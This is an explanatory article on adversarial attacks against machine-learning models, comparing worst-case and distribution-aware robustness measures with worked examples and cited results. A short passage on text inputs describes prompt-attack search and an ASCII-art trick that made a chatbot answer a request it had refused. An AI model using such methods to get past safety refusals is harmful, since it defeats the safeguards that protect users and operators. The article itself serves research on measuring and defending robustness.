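# Worst-Case and Distribution-Aware Analysis of Adversarial Attacks, and the Cost of Searching High-Dimensional Inputs

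## Adversarial examples, perturbation sets and threat models

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model is a deliberate change to an input, often too small for a person to notice, that makes the model fail. The best-studied case is image classification, where an attacker shifts the colours of a photograph by a few shades so that the model misidentifies the object in it. Researchers have built similar attacks on spam filters, malware detectors, speech recognition and chatbots. Worst-case analysis evaluates a model by the most harmful change an attacker could make, however rare that change is among all possible changes. Distribution-aware analysis evaluates it by how often it fails when the changes follow a stated probability distribution. The two can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model, largely because an image or a text has so many parts that it can change in an enormous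 number of ways.

### Classifiers and their inputs

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns one of a fixed list of labels. A neural network does this by computing a probability for each label and returning the most likely one. These probabilities depend on the network's parameters θ, which training adjusts to reduce a loss L(θ, x, y). The loss is small when the network gives the correct label y a high probability and large when it does not. The usual loss is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, so a network that gives the correct label a probability of 90% has a loss of about 0.1, and one that gives it 1% has a loss of about 4.6.

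The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives the rate at which the loss changes as each input value increases. Training uses the gradient with respect to θ to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps θ fixed and uses the input gradient to raise it.

The network receives an image as a list of numbers, and the length of that list is the input dimension, d. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, so d is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 and the image is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of this size. Images in the larger ImageNet collection are commonly 224 by 224 pixels, which gives d = 150,528.

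A classifier divides the input space into one or more regions for each label, and the surface where two regions meet is a decision boundary. A boundary can put every test image on the correct side and still leave some of them open to attack. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two groups of points on a plane. A straight line separates the points perfectly, but when a small square around each point represents the changes an attacker may make, the line cuts through several of the squares. A boundary that avoids every square has to bend considerably.

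### Perturbations and their size

The change to the input is called a perturbation, written δ. It is a list of d numbers, and the model receives x + δ in place of x. The perturbation set contains every δ that we assume the attacker can use. For images, this set is nearly always a ball, which contains every δ whose size is at most a budget ε. Size is measured by a norm, and two norms matter most.

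- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²). It limits the total amount of change.
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, max |δᵢ|. It limits each value separately and puts no limit on how many values change.

Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and models usually rescale this to the range from 0 to 1, so one level is 1/255. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker move each value up or down by as many as 8 levels. If a pixel has red 200, green 120 and blue 3, the attacker can set red anywhere from 192 to 208, green from 112 to 128, and blue from 0 to 11, since no value can fall below zero. The attacker can change all 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image at once, choosing the change to each pixel independently.

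*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 defended models under the now-standard budgets: ℓ∞ 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 4/255 for ImageNet, and ℓ2 0.5 for CIFAR-10. The two CIFAR-10 budgets describe quite different attackers. Moving all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. An attacker with the ℓ2 budget can spread it evenly, moving each value by a little over 2 levels, or use it all to move one value by 127 levels, far beyond the 8 that the ℓ∞ budget allows.

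The size limit is meant to keep perturbations small enough that the true label doesn't change, so that any change in the model's answer is a mistake. This holds only roughly. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found that people also misclassified many of the perturbed CIFAR-10 images that its strongest model got wrong. Some perturbations inside a standard norm ball evidently alter an image so much that people can't classify it correctly either, but benchmarks still count these cases as model errors.

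The word "fails" is also ambiguous. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality*, distinguish three definitions: the model's answer on x + δ differs from (1) its answer on x, (2) the true label of x + δ, or (3) the true label of x. The three nearly coincide when the model is accurate and the perturbation is too small to change the true label. Image benchmarks generally use the third, under which an adversarial example is a perturbed input within the perturbation set that the model labels as something other than y.

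### How researchers found them

Deliberate evasion of learned classifiers is older than deep learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces it to theoretical work in 1988 and to attacks on linear spam filters in 2004. In 2013, two groups independently made the surprising discovery that neural networks with excellent test accuracy were just as easy to fool. One of the groups, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*.

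They picked a wrong label and looked for the smallest perturbation, in the ℓ2 norm, that made the network return that label while keeping every pixel value valid. Solving this exactly is hard, so they approximated the solution with a general-purpose optimiser. The method worked on every sample they tried, for every network they studied. One set of pictures shows assorted photographs beside near-identical copies that the image network AlexNet all labelled "ostrich".

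Szegedy and colleagues also tested adversarial examples made for one network on other networks. On handwritten digits, the second network misclassified 2% to 87% of these examples, depending on the pair of networks. So an attacker can sometimes fool a model without using it to make the examples.

A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow optimisation with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

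δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The attack computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every input value by the full budget ε in the direction that raises the loss. On handwritten digits, ε was 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white. A simple linear classifier misclassified 99.9% of the attacked images, and a stronger network misclassified 89.4%. Training the stronger kind of network on a mixture of clean and attacked images cut its error on attacked images to 17.9%, though that figure covers only this one-step attack.

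### Threat models

A claim that a model is robust means little without a threat model, which specifies the attacker the model is meant to withstand. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides a threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The paper insists that defenders state one, because otherwise no experiment could refute their claims. If a defence claims to withstand ℓ2 perturbations of up to 1.5, an attack that uses a different norm may be worth knowing about, but it does not refute that claim.

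**Goal.** An untargeted attacker wants the model to output any wrong label, while a targeted attacker wants a particular one, as in the ostrich example. In some settings, only one kind of error helps the attacker. For example, a malware author wants a detector to classify a malicious program as harmless, and gains nothing if it classifies a harmless program as malicious.

**Knowledge.** A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its parameters, and can therefore compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. Those outputs may be probabilities, from which the attacker can estimate a gradient by trying nearby inputs, or bare labels, which give less information. A black-box attacker can also build a substitute model, attack it, and hope that the same adversarial examples fool the original model.

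Most evaluations assume white-box access. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) explains that this access permits the strongest attacks and so gives the most accurate measure of a defence. The assumption also follows an older principle from cryptography, that a defender should assume the attacker knows how the system works and keep secret only what is easy to replace, such as a key. Carlini and colleagues point out that robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box ones, but not vice versa.

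An attacker's **abilities** include the perturbation set, the parts of the input the attacker can change, and the computation available. The norm ball is a convenient perturbation set, but it is the wrong one for many real attackers. A malware author can rewrite as much of a program as necessary, provided it still does its damage. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial phishing-page detector that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers who went through these samples found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images, and none had used optimisation.

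Carlini and colleagues concede that norm-limited threat models are "highly limited". They defend them because the definition is exact and because a model that fails against small norm-limited changes will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings. This is a reasonable case for using the norm ball as a minimum test, but it gives no reason to think that a model that passes is safe from other changes, such as cropping.

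### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). The name comes from optimisation, where the aim is usually to minimise a function, but the attacker uses the gradient to increase the loss. The attack has three steps.

1. Start at a random point in the perturbation set around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point and move every input value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
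3. If any value has left the perturbation set, return it to the nearest allowed value. Then go back to step 2, for a set number of rounds.

Mądry and colleagues write one round of this as

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

where Π is the return to the perturbation set. For an ℓ∞ ball that return is trivial, because each value has its own limits. Suppose a green value starts at 120, the budget is 8 levels, the step is 2, and the random start puts the value at 123. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the value goes to 125, then 127, then 129, which is over the limit, so the attack sets it back to 128. All the other 3,071 values move in the same rounds, and the gradient changes as they do, which is what the one-step method misses. PGD remains a search, though. When it comes back with nothing, a harmful perturbation may still exist.

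Adversarial training runs such an attack inside the training loop. For each batch of training images, PGD searches for perturbations that raise the loss, and the training algorithm then adjusts θ to lower the loss on the perturbed images with their correct labels. The aim is to find the θ that minimises the average, over the data, of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where the maximum is over every δ in the perturbation set.

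On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained a network this way with a budget of 8 levels and seven steps of 2 levels each. It labelled 87.3% of clean test images correctly, and 45.8% when they attacked it with twenty steps of PGD. The same network with ordinary training reached 95.2% on clean images. The recipe has changed little since then. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses the same budget and step size, with ten steps in training for most of its methods. Results have still improved a lot, and the most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison gets 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under AutoAttack, a standard group of four attacks. After roughly a decade of work on these very small images, that model still mislabels about one in four under attack, including those it mislabels without an attack.

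### Text as an input

Text is also high-dimensional, but in a different way. A language model receives it as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. If, for example, an attacker may add 20 tokens to a prompt and choose each freely from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 100,000²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings.

A colour value of 120 looks almost the same as 119 or 121, but adjacent entries in a vocabulary may be unrelated words, with nothing halfway between them. The model converts each token into a vector, and an attacker with white-box access can compute a gradient for that vector, but following the gradient usually leads to a point that corresponds to no token. *TIGER* (2026), which concerns the recovery of private training text from gradients, describes the same obstacle. The optimised vectors have to be mapped back to valid tokens, and the search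 grows with both vocabulary and sequence length. *TROPT* (2026), a framework for prompt attacks, therefore treats the task as combinatorial search. The attacker fixes a position in the prompt and looks for the short string to place there that brings the model closest to a chosen output.

A norm also doesn't capture what it means for two texts to be "the same". Vassilev and colleagues cite an attack that changes the characters in a request but keeps its meaning, by drawing a forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard characters. A chatbot that refused a request containing the plain word answered when the word was drawn this way.

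### Two questions for the defender

For a model f, an input x with correct label y, and a perturbation set, adversarial robustness means that f(x + δ) = y for every δ in the set. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that f(x + δ) = y when δ is drawn from a distribution over perturbations that the defender chooses. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two.

Suppose the harmful perturbations fill one part in a trillion of the set. The answer to the first question is yes, as it would be if they filled half. The answer to the second depends on the distribution. If every perturbation in the set is equally likely, the model is right with probability 0.999999999999. If an attacker instead chooses the perturbations by running PGD, and usually finds the harmful part, the model is usually wrong, even though the model and the set are the same.

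## Measures of robustness from the average case to the worst case

Adversarial robustness and probabilistic robustness sit at opposite ends of a range of measures. To write both as formulas, let Δ be the perturbation set, and let 1[·] be an indicator, which equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Adversarial robustness at x is

AR(x, y) = 1 − sup 1[f(x + δ) ≠ y], over all δ in Δ

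The supremum (sup) is the least upper bound, which here is the largest value the indicator takes. One failure anywhere in Δ makes the supremum 1, so AR is either 0 or 1. Averaging AR over the data gives the share of inputs for which no perturbation causes failure.

Probabilistic robustness has an expectation where adversarial robustness has a supremum:

PR(x, y; μ) = E 1[f(x + δ) = y], for δ drawn from μ

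Here μ is the perturbation distribution, which gives no probability to anything outside Δ. PR can take any value from 0 to 1.

Webb and colleagues gave the first formal definition of this kind in 2019. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (Wang, Webb and Rainforth, 2019) restates their measure as the probability that f(x′) differs from f(x) when x′ is drawn from a distribution centred on x, so lower is better. The measure ignores the correct label, so a network that gives the same wrong answer everywhere gets a perfect score. Wang, Webb and Rainforth therefore replace f(x) with the correct label and average over the data. This gives the ordinary error rate on randomly perturbed inputs, which equals 1 minus the average of PR.

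A small example shows how far the two measures can disagree. Suppose Δ contains exactly 1,000 perturbations and μ makes them equally likely.

- **Model A** fails on exactly 1 of the 1,000 perturbations, for every input.
- **Model B** never fails on 80% of inputs. On the other 20% it fails on 500 of the 1,000 perturbations.

Model A has a probabilistic robustness of 99.9% and an adversarial robustness of 0%. Model B has a probabilistic robustness of 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90% and an adversarial robustness of 80%. The two measures rank the models in opposite order, with gaps of 9.9 and 80 percentage points.

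Wang, Webb and Rainforth describe a similar choice in medical imaging, where scanners in different hospitals add different random noise. One network might withstand every perturbation on 80% of scans but often give wrong answers under noise on the remaining 20%, which could lead to many misdiagnoses. They would prefer a network that withstands 95% of random perturbations overall, even if it is adversarially robust on far fewer scans, which is sensible as long as nobody is choosing the noise.

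### Tolerating a small share of failures

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, set a pass mark for each input. They choose a tolerance ρ, such as 1%, and count an input as robust if its failure probability under μ is at most ρ. The score is the share of inputs that pass:

ProbAcc(ρ) = share of inputs (x, y) for which P[f(x + δ) ≠ y] ≤ ρ

This differs from averaging PR because, at ρ = 1%, an input that fails 2% of the time and one that fails every time both count as failures. At this tolerance, Model A scores 100% and Model B scores 80%. Lowering ρ to 0.05% reduces Model A's score to zero, since its failure probability on every input is 0.1%.

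Robey and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with several methods, including one designed to do well on this measure. They drew perturbations uniformly from the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 and also attacked each network with PGD. The results for three of their networks are below.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under random noise | ProbAcc at ρ = 1% | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
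| Ordinary | 94.38% | 91.31% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 84.38% | 84.15% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
| Robey and colleagues' method | 93.82% | 93.77% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

The third network is the most robust of the three to random noise, by a clear margin at the 1% tolerance, but the least robust to attack. Nearly nine in ten test images pass the 1% test, yet PGD finds a harmful perturbation for almost all of them.

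Counting failures doesn't measure how wrong the model is, so Robey and colleagues also define versions that use the loss. The ρ-essential supremum, called value at risk in finance, is the smallest number u such that the loss exceeds u with probability at most ρ. At ρ = 0 it becomes the essential supremum, which can be lower than the true maximum because it excludes any set of perturbations with probability zero. If μ is a continuous distribution, every individual perturbation has probability zero, so an isolated harmful perturbation wouldn't affect the essential supremum.

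The ρ-essential supremum is hard to optimise, and for training they replace it with the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the mean loss in the worst ρ of cases:

CVaR = min over α of { α + E[max(L(θ, x + δ, y) − α, 0)] / ρ }

The best α is the cut-off above which the worst fraction ρ of losses lie, and the second term adds the average amount by which those losses exceed it. Suppose that in the example above a correct answer has a loss of 0.1 and a wrong answer a loss of 4.6. For Model A at ρ = 1%, the worst 10 of the 1,000 perturbations have one loss of 4.6 and nine of 0.1, with a mean of 0.55. The formula gives the same result with α = 0.1: 0.1 + (4.5/1,000)/0.01 = 0.55. The ρ-essential supremum is only 0.1, because just one perturbation in 1,000 has a higher loss, which is less than 1%. CVaR is never lower than the ρ-essential supremum, and here it is higher because its average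 includes the wrong answer.

At ρ = 1, CVaR is the average loss, and it approaches the essential supremum as ρ shrinks towards zero. The expression in braces is convex in α for any network, so gradient descent on random samples can find the minimum. PGD, by contrast, is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation.

### Does tolerance make learning easier?

Robey and colleagues argue that tolerating rare failures also reduces sample complexity, the number of training examples needed to get close, with high probability, to the best classifier in some class. For any ρ₀ between 0 and ½, they construct a class of classifiers for which learning with zero tolerance takes on the order of log₂(1/ρ₀) examples, but learning with any tolerance from ρ₀ to 1 − ρ₀ takes a constant number, as ordinary learning does.

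If ρ₀ is one in a million, log₂(1/ρ₀) is about 20, so the gap in this construction grows slowly. Robey and colleagues cite other constructions in which no finite number of examples is enough for adversarial learning. These results prove that such classes exist, but they don't establish whether neural networks trained on photographs behave the same way.

Another of their results compares the error of the best classifier that ignores perturbations with the error, at tolerance ρ, of the best robust linear classifier. The data are two classes of points, each scattered in a bell-shaped cloud in d dimensions, and the perturbations are drawn uniformly from an ℓ2 ball. The gap between the two errors shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d for any fixed ρ above zero (up to ½), but doesn't shrink at ρ = 0.

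Robey and colleagues present this as a way to avoid the usual trade-off between accuracy and robustness. But it also means that in this setting, when d is large, withstanding 99% of random perturbations is hardly any harder than being accurate on clean inputs, so a model can pass such a test without gaining much protection.

### A sliding scale from the mean to the maximum

A year earlier, Rice, Bair and colleagues, in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, had connected the two ends with a single formula. They take the q-norm of the loss over the perturbation distribution:

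‖L‖_q = ( E[ L(θ, x + δ, y)^q ] )^(1/q), for δ drawn from μ

At q = 1, this norm is the average loss. Raising q gives high losses more weight, and as q goes to infinity, the norm approaches the maximum loss over the perturbations that μ can produce, provided the loss is smooth. This norm is separate from the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm that limits the size of δ.

For Model A, the average loss is about 0.10. At q = 10, the single failure dominates the sum, so the result is about 4.6 × (1/1,000)^(1/10), or 2.3. At q = 100, the result is 4.3, close to the maximum of 4.6. The table applies all the measures so far to the two models, averaging over inputs.

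| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic robustness | 99.9% | 90% |
| ProbAcc at ρ = 1% | 100% | 80% |
| Average loss (q = 1) | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| CVaR at ρ = 1% | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Loss at q = 10 | 2.31 | 0.94 |
| Maximum loss (q = ∞) | 4.60 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial robustness | 0% | 80% |

Model A is better on the first four rows and Model B on the last three.

The ranking of real networks can also change with q. Rice and colleagues compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with an adversarially trained one, using perturbations spread uniformly over an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.03, or about 8/255. At q = 1, the ordinary network had the lower loss, 0.453 against 0.733. By q = 10 it had the higher loss, 0.841 against 0.734. At q = 1,000 the ordinary network's loss was 4.991, while the adversarially trained network's had risen only to 0.796. Under PGD, at the worst-case end of the scale,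 the losses were 18.142 and 1.411.

The jump from 4.991 to 18.142 is surprising because q = 1,000 already gives rare events a lot of weight. A group of perturbations with probability p and loss L makes the norm at least L × p^(1/q). At q = 1,000, even a group with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰ would make the norm at least 79% of the group's loss. Either the perturbations that PGD finds are far rarer than that, or Rice and colleagues' sampling method missed them when estimating the norm.

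Rice and colleagues think the robustness people want probably lies between the average case and the worst case. They point out that the worst case is meaningless for Gaussian noise, which has no maximum size, because a perturbation can be large enough to replace the image altogether. An intermediate q still gives a usable number. Robey and colleagues object that q is hard to choose because it is hard to interpret. It is hard to say what a model with a low loss at q = 50 is safe against, whereas a tolerance of ρ = 1% has a plain meaning.

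### When the distribution is known only to lie in a family

Every measure since adversarial robustness has needed a particular μ. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, point out that evaluators rarely know it, and that the uniform and Gaussian distributions common in this research are only illustrations. They assume that μ belongs to some family F of distributions on Δ and take the lowest robustness that any of them gives:

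FM(x, y) = inf PR(x, y; μ), over all μ in F

The infimum (inf) is the greatest lower bound. Wang and colleagues call this measure non-parametric probabilistic robustness, and "family minimum" is a shorter name for it. They prove that, for any μ in F,

AR ≤ FM ≤ PR

The right-hand inequality holds because the lowest value in a family can't exceed the value for any one member. The left-hand inequality has two cases. If AR(x, y) = 0, the inequality holds because a probability can't be negative. If AR(x, y) = 1, no perturbation in Δ causes failure, so the model is right with probability 1 under every distribution on Δ, and FM is also 1. Averaging over inputs preserves both inequalities.

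If F contains every distribution on Δ, then FM = AR. We have just seen that both equal 1 when no harmful perturbation exists. If a harmful perturbation δ* exists, F includes the distribution that puts all its probability on δ*. The model is never right under that distribution, so FM is 0, the same as AR.

Forbidding distributions that put all their probability on one point usually doesn't keep the family minimum above adversarial robustness. A neural network's output changes continuously with its input, so a perturbation that clearly causes failure is surrounded by others that do too. A continuous distribution can concentrate on that small region and bring the family minimum to zero. Wang and colleagues note an exception when the harmful perturbations have no volume. Otherwise, F must exclude distributions that concentrate on the harmful region, and an evaluator needs a reason to exclude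 them.

The family minimum can depend heavily on which distributions F contains, as Models A and B show. Suppose F contains every distribution that makes no perturbation more than 100 times as likely as it is under the uniform distribution. Each of the 1,000 perturbations then has a probability of at most 10%. The worst distribution for Model A puts 10% on the one harmful perturbation, so the family minimum is 90%. For Model B it is 80%, because on the vulnerable inputs the distribution can put 10% on each of ten harmful perturbations, so the model always fails on those inputs. Raising the limit from 100 times to 1,000 times lowers the family minimum for Model A from 90% to zero.

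The distribution in this family that raises the expected loss most is spread evenly over the worst 1% of perturbations, and the expected loss under it is CVaR at ρ = 1%. So CVaR, though defined using a single known distribution, is also an upper bound on the expected loss under every distribution in the family.

The equality between FM and AR above assumes that μ can differ from one input to the next. If the same distribution must apply to all inputs, the unrestricted minimum is the accuracy when the single most harmful perturbation is added to every image, which is at least as high as AR. Camera noise may vary with the input, since it may be stronger in the dark parts of an image, while a drift in temperature may affect every image in the same way.

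### Searching for a bad distribution

Wang and colleagues estimate the family minimum using a Gaussian mixture, a weighted combination of several bell-shaped distributions.

1. Keep the classifier fixed, and train a small second network to output the weights, centres and shapes of the Gaussians. These can depend on the image, its label, both or neither.
2. Draw perturbations from the mixture in a space of 128 or 256 dimensions, enlarge them to the size of the image by interpolation, and squash each value so that it stays within the budget.
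3. Adjust the second network to reduce the margin by which the classifier prefers the correct label to its strongest rival. Repeat this over the training images.
4. On the test images, draw perturbations from the finished distribution and count how often the classifier is right.

The smaller space keeps the problem manageable. The full covariance matrix of one Gaussian has about 9.4 million entries over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, compared with 16,384 in 128 dimensions.

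Wang and colleagues tested ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image network, with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, twice the usual one. They counted only images that the network labels correctly when nothing is added. It stayed correct 97.21% of the time under uniform noise, 95.28% under Gaussian noise, and 76.29% under the learned distribution. Under AutoAttack, it stayed correct on 0.00% of images. The learned distribution causes failure about eight times as often as uniform noise, but it still gives a robustness of 76% for a network that an attacker can make fail on every image.

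The order matches the theorem's prediction, but 76.29% is higher than the true family minimum. Gaussian mixtures are a restricted family, so their lowest value cannot be below the minimum over a larger family that contains them. Variants of the method gave lower figures on the same network and budget. Letting the mixture depend only on the label gave 64.88%. When Wang and colleagues also dropped the enlargement step and worked directly on full-size images, they got 36.92%. They left this version out of their main results because it took a lot of computation and its training was unstable.

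The search also seems to miss bad distributions within its own family. Wang and colleagues prove that letting μ depend on the input cannot raise the true minimum, since a distribution that is free to vary can also stay the same. Yet a seven-part mixture that depended on neither the image nor the label gave 73.25%, while one that depended on the image gave 84.17%. The second figure should have been no higher than the first. These estimates are therefore upper bounds on the family minimum, just as accuracy under PGD is an upper bound on adversarial robustness.

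Wang and colleagues' limit on the error from using a mixture is the total variation distance between the worst distribution in the full family and the closest available mixture. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. A distribution concentrated on one point is at the maximum distance, 1, from every continuous mixture, so if the full family includes such distributions, the limit allows an error of 100 percentage points.

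The measure is designed for background noise, vibrating sensors and unsophisticated attackers who add noise at random, not for skilled attackers. When the exact noise distribution is unknown, finding one that is much worse than uniform noise is valuable even if it isn't the worst possible.

### Moving the whole data distribution

Wasserstein distributional robustness sounds like another way to allow for an unknown μ, but it concerns a different distribution. The measures above keep each input where it is and vary the noise around it. Here, the attacker replaces the whole distribution P of labelled inputs with another distribution Q, and the limit is on how far apart the two are:

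W_p(P, Q) = min ( E[ ‖x′ − x‖^p ] )^(1/p), over all ways of moving P onto Q

Each way of moving P onto Q pairs original inputs x with changed inputs x′, and the attacker can't alter the labels. The model's robustness is its lowest accuracy over all Q with W_p(P, Q) ≤ ε.

When p is infinite, the limit applies to the largest movement of any input, and the measure is the same as ordinary adversarial robustness. When p = 1, the limit applies to the average movement, so the attacker can move some inputs less and others more. Suppose an attacker needs to move one image by 4 colour levels to make the model fail, and another by 10. With a limit of 8 levels for each image, only the first attack works. With a limit of 8 on the average, both work, because the average is 7. Both also work at p = 2, where the root mean square is about 7.6.

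For the same ε, a finite p gives the attacker more freedom, so accuracy under this distributional measure can be lower than adversarial robustness, the usual worst-case measure.

*Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2023) compared two attacks on leading networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, average accuracy was 57.66% under AutoAttack, which limits each image separately, and 45.46% under the paper's own attack at p = 2. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, average accuracy was 75.78% under AutoAttack and 61.69% under the paper's attack.

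Bai and colleagues' result depended on the loss they used in the attack. With the standard loss and the ℓ∞ budget, their attack left accuracy at 61.32%, higher than under AutoAttack, even though the attacker had more freedom. They got the lower figure only with a loss that leaves images alone once the model has mislabelled them, which saves the budget for images that are harder to attack.

The choice of p can also confuse comparisons between proofs and experiments. *Tight Robustness Certificates and Wasserstein Distributional Attacks for Deep Neural Networks* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) observes that most of the tight upper bounds on a model's loss in this field are for p = 1, while most attacks limit each input separately, as with p = ∞. If the bound is far above the loss the attack achieves, the bound may be loose or the attack weak, but part of the gap may exist only because the bound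 covers an attacker with more freedom than the attack had.

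## Why the worst case is the fallback when the attacker is unknown

The argument for worst-case analysis is meant for defenders who don't know how often each perturbation will occur. Defenders who do know should use that knowledge. The argument has three premises.

1. The defender has no reliable probability distribution for future attacks.
2. Attackers choose perturbations after studying the defence, so the frequencies of past attacks shift towards whatever the current model gets wrong.
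3. A limit on the harm from the worst perturbation in a set also limits the failure rate under every distribution on that set.

If all three are true, the worst-case limit is the one that holds without knowledge of the distribution.

The third premise, from the previous section, is that adversarial robustness is never higher than probabilistic robustness, whatever the distribution on the perturbation set Δ. A model with an adversarial robustness of 75% therefore fails at most 25% of the time under any distribution on Δ, including one that an attacker designs with full knowledge of the model. No limit below 25% would hold for every distribution, because the worst case is one of them.

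A failure rate measured under one distribution is much weaker evidence about the failure rate under another. If the new distribution makes no perturbation more than k times as likely as the old one did, the failure rate can rise by a factor of at most k. With k = 1,000, a model that fails on one uniform draw in a million would fail on at most one in a thousand draws from the new distribution. But an attacker who runs PGD and submits the best result puts all the probability on a single point, so no finite k satisfies the condition.

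### Knight's uncertainty and Wald's rule

The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), distinguished risk, where people know or can measure the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they have no sound basis for assigning any. Bai and colleagues apply this distinction to machine learning, classing a network's random starting values as risk and how well a dataset describes reality as uncertainty. Next year's attacks are also uncertain in Knight's sense.

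In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald studied a rule for choosing without probabilities, now called the minimax rule. Under this rule, one chooses the option whose largest possible expected loss is smallest. Adversarial training has the same form, since it looks for the parameters that minimise the maximum loss.

In an invented example of the rule, a firm must choose between two detectors of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. One detector examines logos and the other examines text. The table gives the share of these pages that each would miss.

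| | Attackers blur the text | Attackers alter the logo |
|---|---|---|
| Logo detector | 10% | 50% |
| Text detector | 40% | 20% |

Under Wald's rule, a firm would pick the text detector, which misses 40% of pages in its worst case, compared with 50% for the logo detector. A firm that was sure 90% of attackers blur the text would pick the logo detector, which would miss 14% of pages on average, compared with 38% for the text detector.

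The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out a rule in 1989 that falls between these positions. The firm lists every distribution it finds plausible and judges each detector by its worst average over the list. If the firm thinks between 60% and 90% of attackers blur the text, the logo detector misses at most 26% and the text detector at most 38%, so the firm picks the logo detector. This is the same idea as the family minimum in the previous section, and Wald's rule is the special case in which the firm finds every distribution plausible.

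The three premises determine which guarantee holds when the firm knows nothing about the attackers. Choosing the detector with the best guarantee is an extra step that doesn't follow from them, and most complaints that worst-case analysis is too cautious are about this step.

### When both sides randomise

The firm can reduce its worst-case miss rate below 40% by choosing a detector at random for each page. If it uses the logo detector a third of the time, it misses 30% of pages with blurred text (⅓ × 10% + ⅔ × 40%) and 30% of pages with altered logos (⅓ × 50% + ⅔ × 20%). If the attackers use each method half the time, the firm misses 30% of pages whichever detector it uses.

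The two figures agree because such a balance exists in every finite game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, as John von Neumann proved in 1928. *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021) gives this proof as the reason people often call von Neumann the founder of game theory. At the balance point, neither side gains from learning the other's probabilities.

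The 30% figure depends on the firm keeping each random choice secret. If attackers can tell which detector will check a page, they alter the logo to evade the logo detector or blur the text to evade the text detector. The firm then misses 43.3% of pages on average, which is worse than using the text detector every time.

An attacker gains nothing by randomising against a fixed classifier, because some single perturbation does at least as well as any mixture of perturbations. If the classifier is randomised, the attacker needs a perturbation that works on many of the possible models. Wang and colleagues cite work by Meunier and colleagues (2021) that analyses robustness as this kind of game between attacker and defender. Randomising the model can therefore improve the worst case, but the defender still has to decide which attacks are possible, and the guarantee still depends on the worst of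 them.

### Who moves first

To assume that attackers adapt is to assume that they act after the defender has chosen a model. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that any attack procedure that does not depend on the defender's model defines a distribution over inputs. The defender can collect samples from it and train a new model to handle them. If the procedure depends on the model's parameters, there is no fixed distribution to learn, since each new model changes the attacks.

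In *Adversarial Machine Learning: Perspectives from Adversarial Risk Analysis*, Ríos Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) trained a standard spam filter on a public dataset, then simulated a spammer who adds one word common in legitimate mail to each spam message. The filter's accuracy fell from 88.6% to 76.1%, and the share of spam it missed rose from 19% to 50%. The word frequencies it had learned were accurate for old spam, and the spammer could use them to choose which words to add.

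Published defences have often done well against the attacks that existed when their designers tested them, then failed against new ones. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year, and circumvented seven of them with attacks designed to defeat them. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that this paper and two earlier ones showed to be weaker than first reported.

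### What attack logs reveal

Defenders usually know more about attackers than the first premise suggests. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reports the phishing study mentioned earlier. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about 9,174 pages. About half of them imitated 40 heavily targeted sites, and the 100 possible adversarial examples came from that half.

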